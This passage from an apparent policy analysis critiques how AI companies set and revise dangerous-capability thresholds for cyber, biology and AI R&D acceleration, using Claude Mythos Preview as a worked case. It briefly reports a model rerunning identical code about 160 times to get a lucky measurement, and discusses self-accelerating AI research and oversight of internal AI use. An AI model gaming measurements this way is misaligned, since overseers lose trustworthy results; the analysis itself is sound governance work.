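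The rule stops helping when nobody knows any of the inputs. Suppose p could be from 1% to 30%, L from $100 million to $10 billion, and C from $20 million to $200 million. The expected loss is then between $1 million and $3 billion, and an advocate on either side can pick plausible values that support their conclusion. A threshold set this way looks like a measurement but mainly reflects how cautious its author is.

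The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* distinguishes uncertainty from ordinary risk, where officials can estimate both the likelihood and the severity of an event. Under uncertainty, they may know that AI helps with some cyberattacks, for example, but be unable to estimate how much more frequent attacks will become. The essay suggests putting less effort into predicting probabilities and more into making society resilient, by reducing vulnerabilities and limiting how far harm can spread.

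*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists decision rules that need no probabilities. A government could prefer measures that help in many futures and never backfire ("no-regret"), measures that nothing else could replace ("minimax"), or measures that insure against only the worst case. In a pilot, most of the rules produced nearly the same ranking, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. If this result holds up, a government could start preparing before it agreed on the odds. But the team rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, none of them more than twice, and did the rating itself.

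### Cyberattacks: which results survive

Anterola and colleagues measure the risk of cyberattacks by expected harm. They are unusually open about which inputs are assumptions, so their paper is a good test of the grading procedure.

The best-supported input is the total. They put worldwide damage from cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This figure comes from a separate study that reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined surveys of British and American victims with data on security spending. (Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, which is better read as a minimum.)

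Most of the other inputs are illustrative. The paper divides the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and gives each a number of attempts, a success rate and a harm per success, chosen so that everything adds up to the total. Ransomware attacks on large companies, for instance, get 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million per success, which makes $100 billion. The paper then assumes that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add 10% more attempts, 60% of which would succeed:

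5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

The 60% is based on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten runs. Adding up the extra harm from all ten kinds of attack gives $67.9 billion a year if the developer lets the public use the model through its servers.

Other assumptions fit the same total equally well. If criminals make 100,000 attempts and 25% succeed, existing damage is still $100 billion, but a 10% increase adds 10,000 attempts and the extra harm doubles to $24 billion. The measured input is also rough, since six successes in ten runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. A second method in the same paper, which multiplies estimates for each phase of an attack, gives 8.4%. The figure of "$67.90 billion" is therefore too precise, although the paper warns readers not to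 rely on the exact amount.

Some of the paper's conclusions are much sturdier than others.

| Result | Does it survive a change of assumptions? |
|---|---|
| Public access adds $67.9 billion of harm a year | No. It ranges from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion with the worldwide total alone |
| Public access adds more than $1 billion a year | Yes, unless the other assumptions are too high by a factor of 68, or about 14 if the worldwide total is at the low end |
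| Access for vetted customers only adds less than $1 billion ($0.32 billion) | No. It fails if slightly more than three times as much misuse gets past the vetting as the paper assumes |
| Mythos Preview can complete a simulated attack that no model before 2026 could | Yes. It doesn't use the harm calculation at all |

The vetting result is the most important one for a company that wants to release a model safely, but it has the least support. The paper assumes, without a source, that vetting would let through only 0.1% of misuse by low-skilled attackers and 0.9% of misuse by more capable criminal groups. The result therefore counts as a convention under the grading procedure, even though the calculation starts from a respectable estimate of worldwide damage.

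The result for public access is robust partly because it would be hard for any model to stay below the $1 billion threshold. Even if a model never completes the simulated attack, the calculation still gives $49.9 billion when the other assumptions stay the same. The threshold would therefore also flag much weaker models, and officials would learn little from it. The $1 billion is also only a rough reference point here, since the figure in state law applies to a single incident and the paper's total covers a whole year.

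The calculation covers only the harm that AI adds and leaves out any help it gives to defenders. Anterola and colleagues calculate that $18.25 billion would remain if defensive AI cancelled all the extra low-skill attacks. But defensive AI might also reduce the damage that criminals already do. If it cut the existing $500 billion by about 14%, it would offset the entire $67.9 billion.

The paper proposes a simpler threshold, under which a model would need stronger safeguards once its rate of completing the simulated attack is distinguishable from zero, within a fixed computing budget and a number of runs agreed in advance. This threshold is better grounded than the dollar figures because it marks a break in a measured trend, though crossing it shows a new ability rather than a known amount of harm.

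Even this rule has a hidden arbitrary threshold, the number of runs. To prevent one lucky run from triggering it, the rule requires the lower end of a standard confidence interval to be above zero. But with the kind of interval the paper specifies, a single success is always enough. One completion in ten runs, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%, so the safeguard does nothing. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 18% chance of triggering the rule in ten runs and an 87% chance in 100. A stricter version could require the lower end to be above 5%, but the choice of 5% would also need to be justified.

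### Biology: an alarm that everyone sets off

Thresholds for biological risk often compare models with human experts. On one test of virology knowledge, experts average 22.1%, and Anthropic treats the threshold as reached when a model scores at least that high. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 47.7%, more than twice the experts' average, according to its system card (the report a company publishes on a model's tests).

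Crossing this threshold is less alarming than it sounds, because Anterola and colleagues list a score of about 30% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. If every leading model for two years has been above the threshold, crossing it no longer distinguishes one from another. As with other benchmarks, a high score on written questions also may not mean much for practical work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted harmless tasks. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time with their safety filters turned off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference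 was not statistically significant.

The trial was too small to show that AI doesn't help novices. Subject experts and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

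A short calculation shows how little a null result from such a small trial should change anyone's mind. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that AI doubles the odds and that it has no effect. If AI doubles the odds, the trial has a 64% chance of finding nothing significant. If AI has no effect, that chance is about 95%. After hearing only that the difference was not significant, the official should put the probability of a doubling at

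0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 40%

The exact counts are somewhat more informative and lower it to roughly 30%. An official who treats the question as settled is falsely reassured.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues also pooled results from all five tasks, and their best estimate was a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They describe the benefit as modest and warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The study is still the best public evidence on novices, and it counts against claims that AI in mid-2025 made them many times more successful. But the interval includes a doubling, so if a threshold were set there, the trial couldn't show whether those models had crossed it.

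### A result of 1.97 against a line of 2

Anthropic has run a different kind of trial, in which experts with doctorates write answers to a difficult biology problem. The company registered two thresholds in advance. It would treat the result as an important signal if experts with the model scored more than twice as high on average as experts with only the internet, or if the answers written with the model contained fewer than 4.5 of 18 possible critical failures.

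| Model | Score relative to the control group | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.97 | 5.8 |

The result on the first threshold depends on a tiny difference in scores. Participants with Opus 4.5 scored an average of 0.668, so a ratio of 1.97 implies that the control group averaged about 0.339. If the control group had averaged 0.334, the ratio would have been 2.

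Anterola and colleagues point out that these ratios come from small samples and have no confidence intervals. Suppose each group had ten people and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15. The 95% interval around 1.97 would then run from about 1.4 to 2.7. With an interval that wide, the trial couldn't show whether the true ratio was above or below 2, or whether Opus 4.5 was more helpful than Opus 4. The trials also gave participants different amounts of time, two days for Opus 4 and four for Opus 4.5.

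No published evidence shows that danger begins at a ratio of 2. Two is just a convenient number, but once it becomes the threshold, people judge every result by its distance from it, an effect called anchoring. Both Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 would have crossed a threshold of 1.8, and neither would have come close to one of 2.5.

The meaning of a twofold gain also varies from trial to trial. A later Anthropic trial gave 20 biologists a more creative task, and those with a model again scored about twice as high as those without. That trial's registered criterion was a significant difference plus full success by at least some participants. The graders did not broadly judge any plan likely to succeed, so Anthropic did not treat the doubling as evidence of the ability it was worried about. That seems reasonable, but it also suggests that the ratio alone was never the right measure.

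### Moving the line

By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic had made the threshold for the expert trial much harder for a model to reach. The system card for that model requires fewer than 1.8 critical failures, down from 4.5, and its description of the threshold no longer mentions the twofold ratio.

Opus 4.6 had 6.6 critical failures, so it would also not have crossed the old threshold, which Anthropic used for Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The next model had 4.3 in April, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of its system card. That would have crossed the old threshold but is well short of the new one.

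Anthropic had warned in the Opus 4.5 system card that it might update the threshold, because even one critical failure would probably ruin a plan and written answers may be a poor guide to practical success. After consulting experts, it concluded that the lower number better represents the obstacles people would face. These reasons are plausible, and the timing doesn't show bad faith. But 4.5 and 1.8 are simply 25% and 10% of 18. If neither number comes from data on how failures affect outcomes, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic changed the threshold to make it more accurate or because the new one was more convenient.

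The same system card gives the Opus 4.5 group's average score as 0.61, while the earlier card gave 0.668, and its account of the trial doesn't explain the difference. With the earlier control group, a score of 0.61 would lower the ratio from 1.97 to 1.80, a change far larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2.

A company can also change a threshold by reinterpreting its wording. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic accepted in its Opus 4.7 system card that many existing models already give "significant help" with novel weapons if its threshold is read literally. Anthropic argued that this reading didn't match the risk it cared about, and said it would probably revise the wording. Later in 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed this higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. A reader told only that the threshold was not crossed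 would miss this doubt, as well as Anthropic's view that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Publishing results on both the old and the new measure would help here too. Anthropic could have stated that Mythos Preview crossed the old threshold and explained why that no longer worried it. Readers could then have judged the explanation instead of having to discover the change themselves.

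### Numbers set as a precaution

Demanding better data also has a drawback, because for some risks the only conclusive data would come from disasters. Cybercrime happens often enough for researchers to correct their estimates. Anterola and colleagues note that sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that there is no record to check a model against, so they proposed no number for biology and instead described what an expert panel would have to estimate first. Such a panel could improve on guesswork, but a government that insisted on observed outcomes would have to wait for an attack.

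Declining to put a number on a risk can also amount to treating it as zero. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the UK's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that it considers less likely than once in 100,000 years. An unprecedented AI risk could fail either condition only because nobody can estimate it well. Even though an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, the country's preparations failed to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

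This is a good argument for acting before the data are complete, but not for any particular threshold. If the possible loss is $1 trillion, a $60 million delay is worthwhile at any probability above 0.006%. Almost any alarm would then justify a delay, whether the threshold was 1.5, 2 or 3. A delay also harms people if it holds up a model that would have helped to develop a vaccine.

A threshold with little data behind it can justify a cheap response more easily than an expensive one. Suppose that crossing the threshold leads only to a second, larger trial, which costs $2 million and would allow the company to prevent a $500 million loss. The trial is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 0.4%, and few people would think that estimate unreasonable for a model that more than doubles experts' scores. The $60 million delay is worthwhile only if the chance is above 12%, so whoever proposes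 it should have to argue for a probability that high.

A precautionary number is therefore defensible if the potential harm is severe, the first response is cheap or reversible, and the label makes clear that the number is a precaution. For the expert trial, such a label might read:

> Our provisional threshold is a score ratio of 2. We chose this value as a precaution, and no data link it to real-world harm. A result crosses the threshold if the upper end of its 95% interval is 2 or higher. A crossing triggers a second trial with at least 100 participants, to be completed within 90 days. We will review the threshold after that trial or in December 2027, whichever comes first. If we change it, we will keep reporting results against the old threshold for one year.

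Under this rule, a result of 1.97 with an interval from 1.4 to 2.7 would have led to a second trial. Acting on any interval that includes 2 makes false alarms more common, which is acceptable when the response is another trial. It also gives the company a reason to run larger trials from the start, since a larger sample narrows the interval and makes a safe model less likely to cause a false alarm.

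## A worked threshold: has AI progress become several times faster?

Nobody can run a trial of what happens when AI takes over AI research, so the leading companies have tied their thresholds for it to the measured speed of AI progress compared with the past. They worry that AI will speed up research, which will produce better AI, which will speed up research again, until safety work and laws can't keep up. Anthropic has published enough scores for outsiders to apply these thresholds to one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview.

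### Three companies' wording

Anterola and colleagues compare the three companies' thresholds. In April 2026, Anthropic's threshold was "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" compared with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause. OpenAI's threshold, from April 2025, is a "generational model improvement" in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is a step as large as the one from o1 to o3, made in four weeks. Google DeepMind's threshold, from September 2025, is "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" because of a model's help, but it doesn't include a number.

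Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years of normal progress in one. If developers normally use three times as much compute each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the "effective scaleup" is 9× a year. Doubling the rate would raise it to 81× a year (9 × 9) rather than 18×.

### When double speed equals five times the speed

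Anthropic's factor of two and OpenAI's factor of five look far apart, but they can amount to the same extra progress:

extra progress = (speed − 1) × duration

Progress at double speed for 12 months gives (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 extra months of progress. Five times the normal speed for three months gives the same amount, (5 − 1) × 3 = 12.

This works only if "several months" means three. If it means six, OpenAI's threshold requires 24 extra months. The two companies also used different baselines, 2024 for OpenAI and originally 2018 to 2024 for Anthropic. If progress was already faster in 2024, OpenAI's threshold is harder to reach.

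Two companies can make the same progress in a year without meeting the same thresholds. A company that runs at five times the normal speed for three months and at normal speed for the next nine makes 24 months of progress and meets both thresholds. A company that runs at double speed all year also makes 24 months of progress but meets only Anthropic's. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose the stricter condition, five times the trend for at least three months, as a common minimum that all three companies should be able to accept.

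The drawback of a fivefold minimum is that a company could run at four times the normal speed for a year, gain 36 extra months of progress and never reach it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), describes the most acute danger as an effective scaleup of roughly 10³ to 10¹⁰ within a year. If the normal scaleup is 9× a year, 10³ takes only about 3.1 times the normal speed (9^3.14 ≈ 1,000). A company could therefore reach the fivefold minimum too late for it to warn of the danger Anthropic describes.

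### The calculation for Claude Mythos Preview

To measure progress, Anterola and colleagues use the ECI, which is slower to saturate than a single benchmark. They compare a company's new model with its previous best:

rate = (new score − earlier score) / (days between releases) × 365

If the two releases are less than three months apart, the rule uses an older model.

Anthropic released Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 with a score of 161. Its previous best model, Opus 4.6, had 152, but it had come out only 61 days earlier. The comparison therefore goes back to Opus 4.5, which had 145 and came out 134 days before Mythos:

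(161 − 145) / 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year

The baseline is the rise from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

(138 − 122) / 357 × 365 ≈ 16.4 points a year

The ratio is 2.66. Both gains are 16 points, so Anthropic made 357 days' worth of progress in 134 days. That is 223 extra days of progress, or about seven months.

| Rule | Result for Mythos Preview | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| Five times the trend for at least three months | 2.66 times | No |
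| Twice the trend, over the same 134 days | 2.66 times | Yes |
| Twelve extra months of progress | About seven months | No |
| "Substantially" faster | 2.66 times | Depends on the reader |

The second and third rows are both reasonable ways to read Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic defines a doubling over a full year, but it also counts a doubling that it expects and hasn't yet observed. If progress had returned to normal after April, the year from the release of Opus 4.5 would have brought about 19 months of progress, short of the 24 needed for a doubling. Reaching 24 would have required about 1.6 times the normal speed for the rest of that year. Whether the threshold had been met in April therefore depended partly on a forecast.

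### How wrong the inputs could be

Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a chart, so the scores may be slightly off. If the gain since Opus 4.5 was 14 points instead of 16, the ratio falls to 2.3, and if it was 18, the ratio rises to 3.0. If the baseline gain is also off by two points, the ratio could range from 2.1 to 3.4.

None of these errors changes the answer to either question about speed. Mythos would have needed a score of about 175 to reach five times the baseline, and a score of 157 would have brought the ratio down to two. It is therefore safe to conclude that progress was not five times faster, but the conclusion that it was more than twice as fast would be wrong if the score were four points too high. An error of that size is possible because Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough for Mythos and reported large error bars.

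The choice of comparison matters more than small errors. Measured from Opus 4.6 alone, Mythos gives a ratio of 3.29, but the period is so short that the extra progress shrinks to less than five months. A two-point error would also matter more, moving the ratio to between 2.6 and 4.0. These problems are a good reason for the three-month rule.

Anthropic instead fitted one straight line to its earlier models and another to its later ones, then divided the second slope by the first. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the second line began. The highest value came from starting at Opus 4.6, which left only two months of data. Switching between reasonable starting points can therefore change whether the ratio meets Anthropic's threshold of two, but none of the ratios reaches the proposed minimum of five.

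The baseline also has to stay fixed. Suppose progress becomes twice as fast every year, and the company compares each year with the one before. The ratio is always two, so it never reaches a threshold of five, even after three years, when progress is eight times as fast as at the start.

All these scores come from Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, which draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models and tests link it to Epoch AI's version, so a score of 161 on one scale isn't equivalent to 161 on the other. Anterola and colleagues cite evidence from Ho and colleagues that the slope doesn't depend much on which benchmarks go into the index. Anthropic, however, names benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty. Both claims may be right, since a trend over several years can be stable even if the newest model's score isn't.

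### What Anthropic concluded

Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview did not cross its threshold, but held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model". It relied mainly on staff's extensive daily use of the model, rather than on the index. The model didn't seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. (Full replacement is the other way to cross the threshold.) In one example, the model reran identical code about 160 times to try to get a lucky measurement.

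A survey of 18 staff members was less clear. One thought that Mythos could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it didn't hold those discussions.

METR (2026) objected strongly to the way Anthropic used a similar survey in its February risk report on Opus 4.6. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research a great deal before it replaced anyone, a possibility Anthropic had overlooked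 in its argument.

The wording of the threshold mattered too. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), readers could have taken the February text to mean doubling researchers' productivity. On 2 April, five days before it released Mythos, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in overall AI capabilities. Under the productivity reading, Mythos would easily have crossed the threshold, since staff reported a roughly fourfold gain. The clarification is sensible, but it shows how much can depend on a phrase that careful readers may interpret differently.

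### More compute or more AI labour

A rise in the index doesn't show what caused it. In Anthropic's example, the normal 9× a year comes from 3× more compute and 3× better algorithms. Suppose a company raises its compute 27-fold in a year while algorithms improve at the usual rate. The scaleup is 27 × 3 = 81×, which is twice the normal speed (9 × 9), with no contribution from AI researchers. The total is also 81× if compute grows 3× and AI researchers make algorithms 27× better.

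The cause matters because only the second kind of acceleration reinforces itself. A company that buys 27 times as much compute this year will struggle to do it again, but AI systems that are better at research can help build still better ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) expresses the condition for this to continue as a number, r, which measures the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because growth in AI labour then outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and fades if r is below 1. Estimates for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9, with substantial uncertainty. At those values, once AI does all the research, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about 18 months, unless something such as a shortage of compute for experiments held it back.

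Anthropic attributed the Mythos jump to human research. The people involved told Anthropic in interviews that the advances behind the jump came without significant help from the AI models of the time. This is the most direct evidence on the question, but Anthropic kept the details from the public and shared more only with outside reviewers. Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos had made major research contributions on its own. In each case, the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind.

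More generally, estimates differ on how much faster labour would speed up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times the fourfold gain its staff reported. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a much lower threshold. Its best guess is that AI progress would be 1.75 times as fast if AI really made the company's staff work four times as fast, though it considers a true fourfold gain very unlikely. If progress depends on labour through a simple power law, Redwood Research's figure implies that a gain of about 5.6 times would be enough to double the pace, while Anthropic's implies that a fourfold gain would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast. The two organisations may define a fourfold gain slightly differently, but the gap is wide enough to change whether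 a future model is judged to have met the threshold.

Anterola and colleagues suggest two checks on the cause of faster progress. AI labour becomes a more likely cause if scores on AI research tasks rise unusually fast at the same time, and compute becomes more likely if a company's use of it jumps. They also argue that the cause may not matter, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare for cyberattacks, biological weapons and job losses either way. This argument is right for an agency deciding how soon to hire staff, but less helpful for deciding whether AI research has begun to accelerate itself.

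In July, Anthropic changed the comparison. Progress must now be double the rate expected without AI and also double the fastest rate the company saw before AI contributed significantly, measured over at least three generations of models. Suppose progress would have slowed to 0.8 times that earlier rate without AI, and AI raises it to 1.6 times. AI has doubled the speed, so the April wording would count this as crossing the threshold if the other conditions held. The July wording would not, because progress is still less than double the earlier rate.

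Anthropic reasons that such progress might continue at a steady pace, whereas it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. The distinction is fair, but the change makes the threshold harder to cross, and the company admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". Mowshowitz expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and thinks they should honour the old one even then.

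### Late signals and missing dates

The calculation always lags behind events. Mythos's score reflects research that Anthropic did with earlier models. Any acceleration caused by Mythos would appear only in its successors' scores, after the company had been using Mythos for months. Anthropic gave this as one reason the jump didn't count against Mythos. Anterola and colleagues see the delay as a reason for every company to accept the threshold, since crossing it would mean that the acceleration had already happened. But the delay makes the threshold less useful to a government that wants a warning.

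Release dates add another problem, because a company can use a model long before selling it. If Mythos was ready six weeks before its release, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 as soon as it was finished, the true gap was 92 days and the ratio was 3.9. A company could also lower its ratio by delaying a release. Releasing Mythos 45 days later would have brought the ratio below two, with no change in the research.

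A rule that relies on public releases would miss models that companies never release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and didn't plan to release it. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model becomes available inside the company, and suggest that auditors may be needed if companies delay releases.

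### The record since April

The jump to Mythos has not clearly turned into a new trend. Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, was only about one point above the pre-Mythos trend line, though it was weaker than Mythos. Model 2 was about 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index, a lead Mowshowitz equates to roughly a month of progress.

Model 2 did much better than Mythos 5 on a test closer to AI research, which asks models to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. It succeeded on 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. A general index can therefore stay almost flat while a model improves substantially at the work the threshold is about.

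In its August risk report, Anthropic concluded that the pace of progress had still not doubled, but SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. The report treats a doubling as a potential early warning, not as proof that the danger has arrived. By the autumn, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's work that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which would add about eight months of progress over a year.

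Epoch AI's public index shows a smaller acceleration across the industry. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and has a fixed score of 150. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That is a gain of 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year, compared with a trend of about 14 a year since September 2024. The ratio is only 1.4, and it is hard to interpret because the trend covers much of the same period.

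Revisions to the index make comparisons over shorter periods risky. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 at release, but its score had been revised to 169 by November. At 14 points a year, normal progress over three months is 3.5 points, so a three-point revision changes the ratio of measured to normal progress over that period by almost 0.9. Anyone who applies the five-times rule to public scores should wait until the scores settle, which further delays a signal that already comes late.

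### What companies could report instead

Direct measures of research automation could give an earlier warning than benchmark scores, and Anthropic already publishes some. *When AI builds itself* reports that lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 and rose more steeply in 2026. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, but the change was visible well before anyone could have confirmed a doubling on an index.

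A more useful figure is the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic it rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. If that 26% no longer takes any staff time, and nothing else changes, the same people can do 1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as much work. AI would have to do half of the work to double their output in this way. Officials can follow the share to see how close that is, though doubling output would not double progress if compute is scarce.

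Chan and colleagues, who include staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, think governments should consider making such reports mandatory and standardised. Current reporting rules either don't properly cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify which indicators to report. The paper suggests three groups of information:

- To judge whether progress could start to feed on itself, companies would report how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers.
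- To detect when it starts, they would report the share of research contributions that come from AI and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient.
- To show whether people are still in control, they would report how they decide to give AI a larger role, how they supervise it, and any incidents.

The first group would help most with attribution. If Anthropic had reported its quarterly compute spending, outsiders could have checked whether a jump in compute came before the jump to Mythos. The second group is easier to distort because each company could define a "research contribution" to suit itself, so a common definition would matter more than frequent reports.

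Companies have good reasons to keep some of these figures from competitors, so Chan and colleagues propose reporting them to governments and outside auditors. The strictest duties would apply to companies whose AI is at the frontier of research ability or above a threshold that regulators would still have to choose. They also raise the possibility of placing independent inspectors inside some companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. An inspector could record the date a model was ready for internal use, which outsiders rarely know but need in order to apply the five-times rule.

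## Should crossing a threshold set off action automatically?

After an inspector confirms that a company's AI research has become five times faster, someone still has to act on that finding. An automatic trigger sets the response in advance, so it takes effect when the threshold is crossed, without a further decision.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal, would have AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research, and the other developers pause related work once they are notified. They study the capability, add safeguards and resume only when they meet a set safety standard. One of the proposal's four versions is voluntary and relies on public pressure.

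### The case for committing early

The argument for automatic triggers needs five premises:

1. A dangerous capability may leave less time to respond than an ordinary political decision takes.
2. Companies and countries find it hardest to slow down at the moment when it matters most.
3. People can agree on who should act, and how, without agreeing on when the danger will come.
4. They can define the threshold well enough to agree later that a model has crossed it.
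5. The response they choose today will still suit the situation.

The premise about time is easy to support. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In 2026 the US government moved fast by its own standards, but it still took four months to respond after Anthropic announced Mythos's hacking abilities. President Trump signed the order on frontier models eight weeks after the announcement, and agencies finished the framework in August. Four months is twice the gap between Mythos and Anthropic's previous model.

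Competition makes late decisions even harder. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter signed by employees of AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. A rule is easier to accept before anyone knows who will cross the threshold first. Once a company has crossed it, that company has a strong reason to argue that the test was faulty, because the rule would now restrict it.

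Mengesha and colleagues think the main attraction of "if-then commitments" is that they fix who acts and how without predicting when a capability will arrive. If it arrives five years later than expected, the rule goes unused until then.

The last two premises are much weaker. Anthropic changed the wording of its research-speed threshold twice between April and July 2026, and both changes affected which models would cross it. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block joint action, as it has in climate negotiations. Committing early may therefore only shift the bargaining from whether to act to whether the threshold has been crossed.

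### RAND's objection

In their RAND study, Sarma and colleagues reject automatic "trip wires" for three reasons. People disagree about how significant a capability is when it appears. The right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully anticipate. Policy did not change dramatically at past milestones, such as when AI passed professional examinations. Sarma and colleagues would use indicators to organise continuing assessment and give officials a common vocabulary, without promising a specific response.

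The historical argument is the weakest of these. No government had attached a trigger to any of those milestones, so the lack of a reaction shows what happens without triggers. An advocate of triggers could cite the same history. Doing nothing may also have been right, since an AI model doesn't endanger anyone by passing an examination.

Events soon after the study also count against it, because they show that policy can change sharply in response to a single model. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the disclosure about Mythos on 7 April pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. Two months later, the government used export controls to force Anthropic's models off the market.

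But the way it changed supports the rest of RAND's objection, because an automatic trigger written in 2023 would probably have measured the wrong thing. The federal threshold of that year counted the computing operations used in training, so it wouldn't have singled out a model for its hacking skill. Officials had to improvise, and they ended up with a secret definition of a covered model.

### Triggers for reassessment

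The RAND study also recommends concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing multiweek software projects alone. This is mostly compatible with its other recommendation, because crossing a reassessment threshold changes an assumption but doesn't itself change policy. If AI can complete such projects, planners should stop relying on scenarios in which advanced AI is far off, but what they do next is still open.

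But the objection to trip wires also applies to reassessment. People who disagree about the significance of a milestone will probably also disagree about whether AI has reached it, especially if its wording is as loose as "substantially automated". An agency that has promised only "ongoing assessment" can also always claim to be doing it. RAND's two recommendations are compatible only if a named official must reassess by a certain date and publish the result.

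### Forcing a decision without fixing it

Such a rule is a review trigger, which obliges someone to examine the evidence and decide but doesn't prescribe the decision. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a fairly detailed one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release. Thresholds would determine when an updated version needs a new evaluation. CAISI would recommend safeguards but couldn't block a release. The developer would decide, then publish the findings and its response.

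Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model without penalty if the review isn't finished in time. If CAISI could complete four evaluations a quarter and companies submitted six models, two would go on sale without a government evaluation, and they might well be the two hardest to test. If models instead had to wait until CAISI finished, the agency could block a release by working slowly. OpenAI benefits from the rule it proposes, though its worry about delays is reasonable. One compromise would be to allow CAISI a single 30-day extension, for which it would have to give public reasons.

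A review avoids acting on false alarms, but harm can occur while it is under way. Suppose a review costs little and always reaches the right answer. Acting automatically is then better than waiting for the review if

p × L × x > (1 − p) × C

where p is the probability that an alarm is right, L is the loss that immediate action would prevent, x is the share of that loss that occurs during the review, and C is the cost of acting. With the invented figures used earlier for a delayed release (p = 31%, L = $500 million and C = $60 million), automatic action is better if more than about 27% of the loss would occur during the review. A stolen model can do most of its damage in the first week, so a company should cut off access at once and investigate afterwards. Job losses build up over years, and a 60-day review costs little by comparison.

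A law could also combine the two approaches by automatically keeping a model off public sale for 30 days while CAISI reviews it. A short hold is much less disruptive than a long delay after a false alarm, and it prevents some of the harm that would otherwise occur during the review.

### Preparing a response without a forecast

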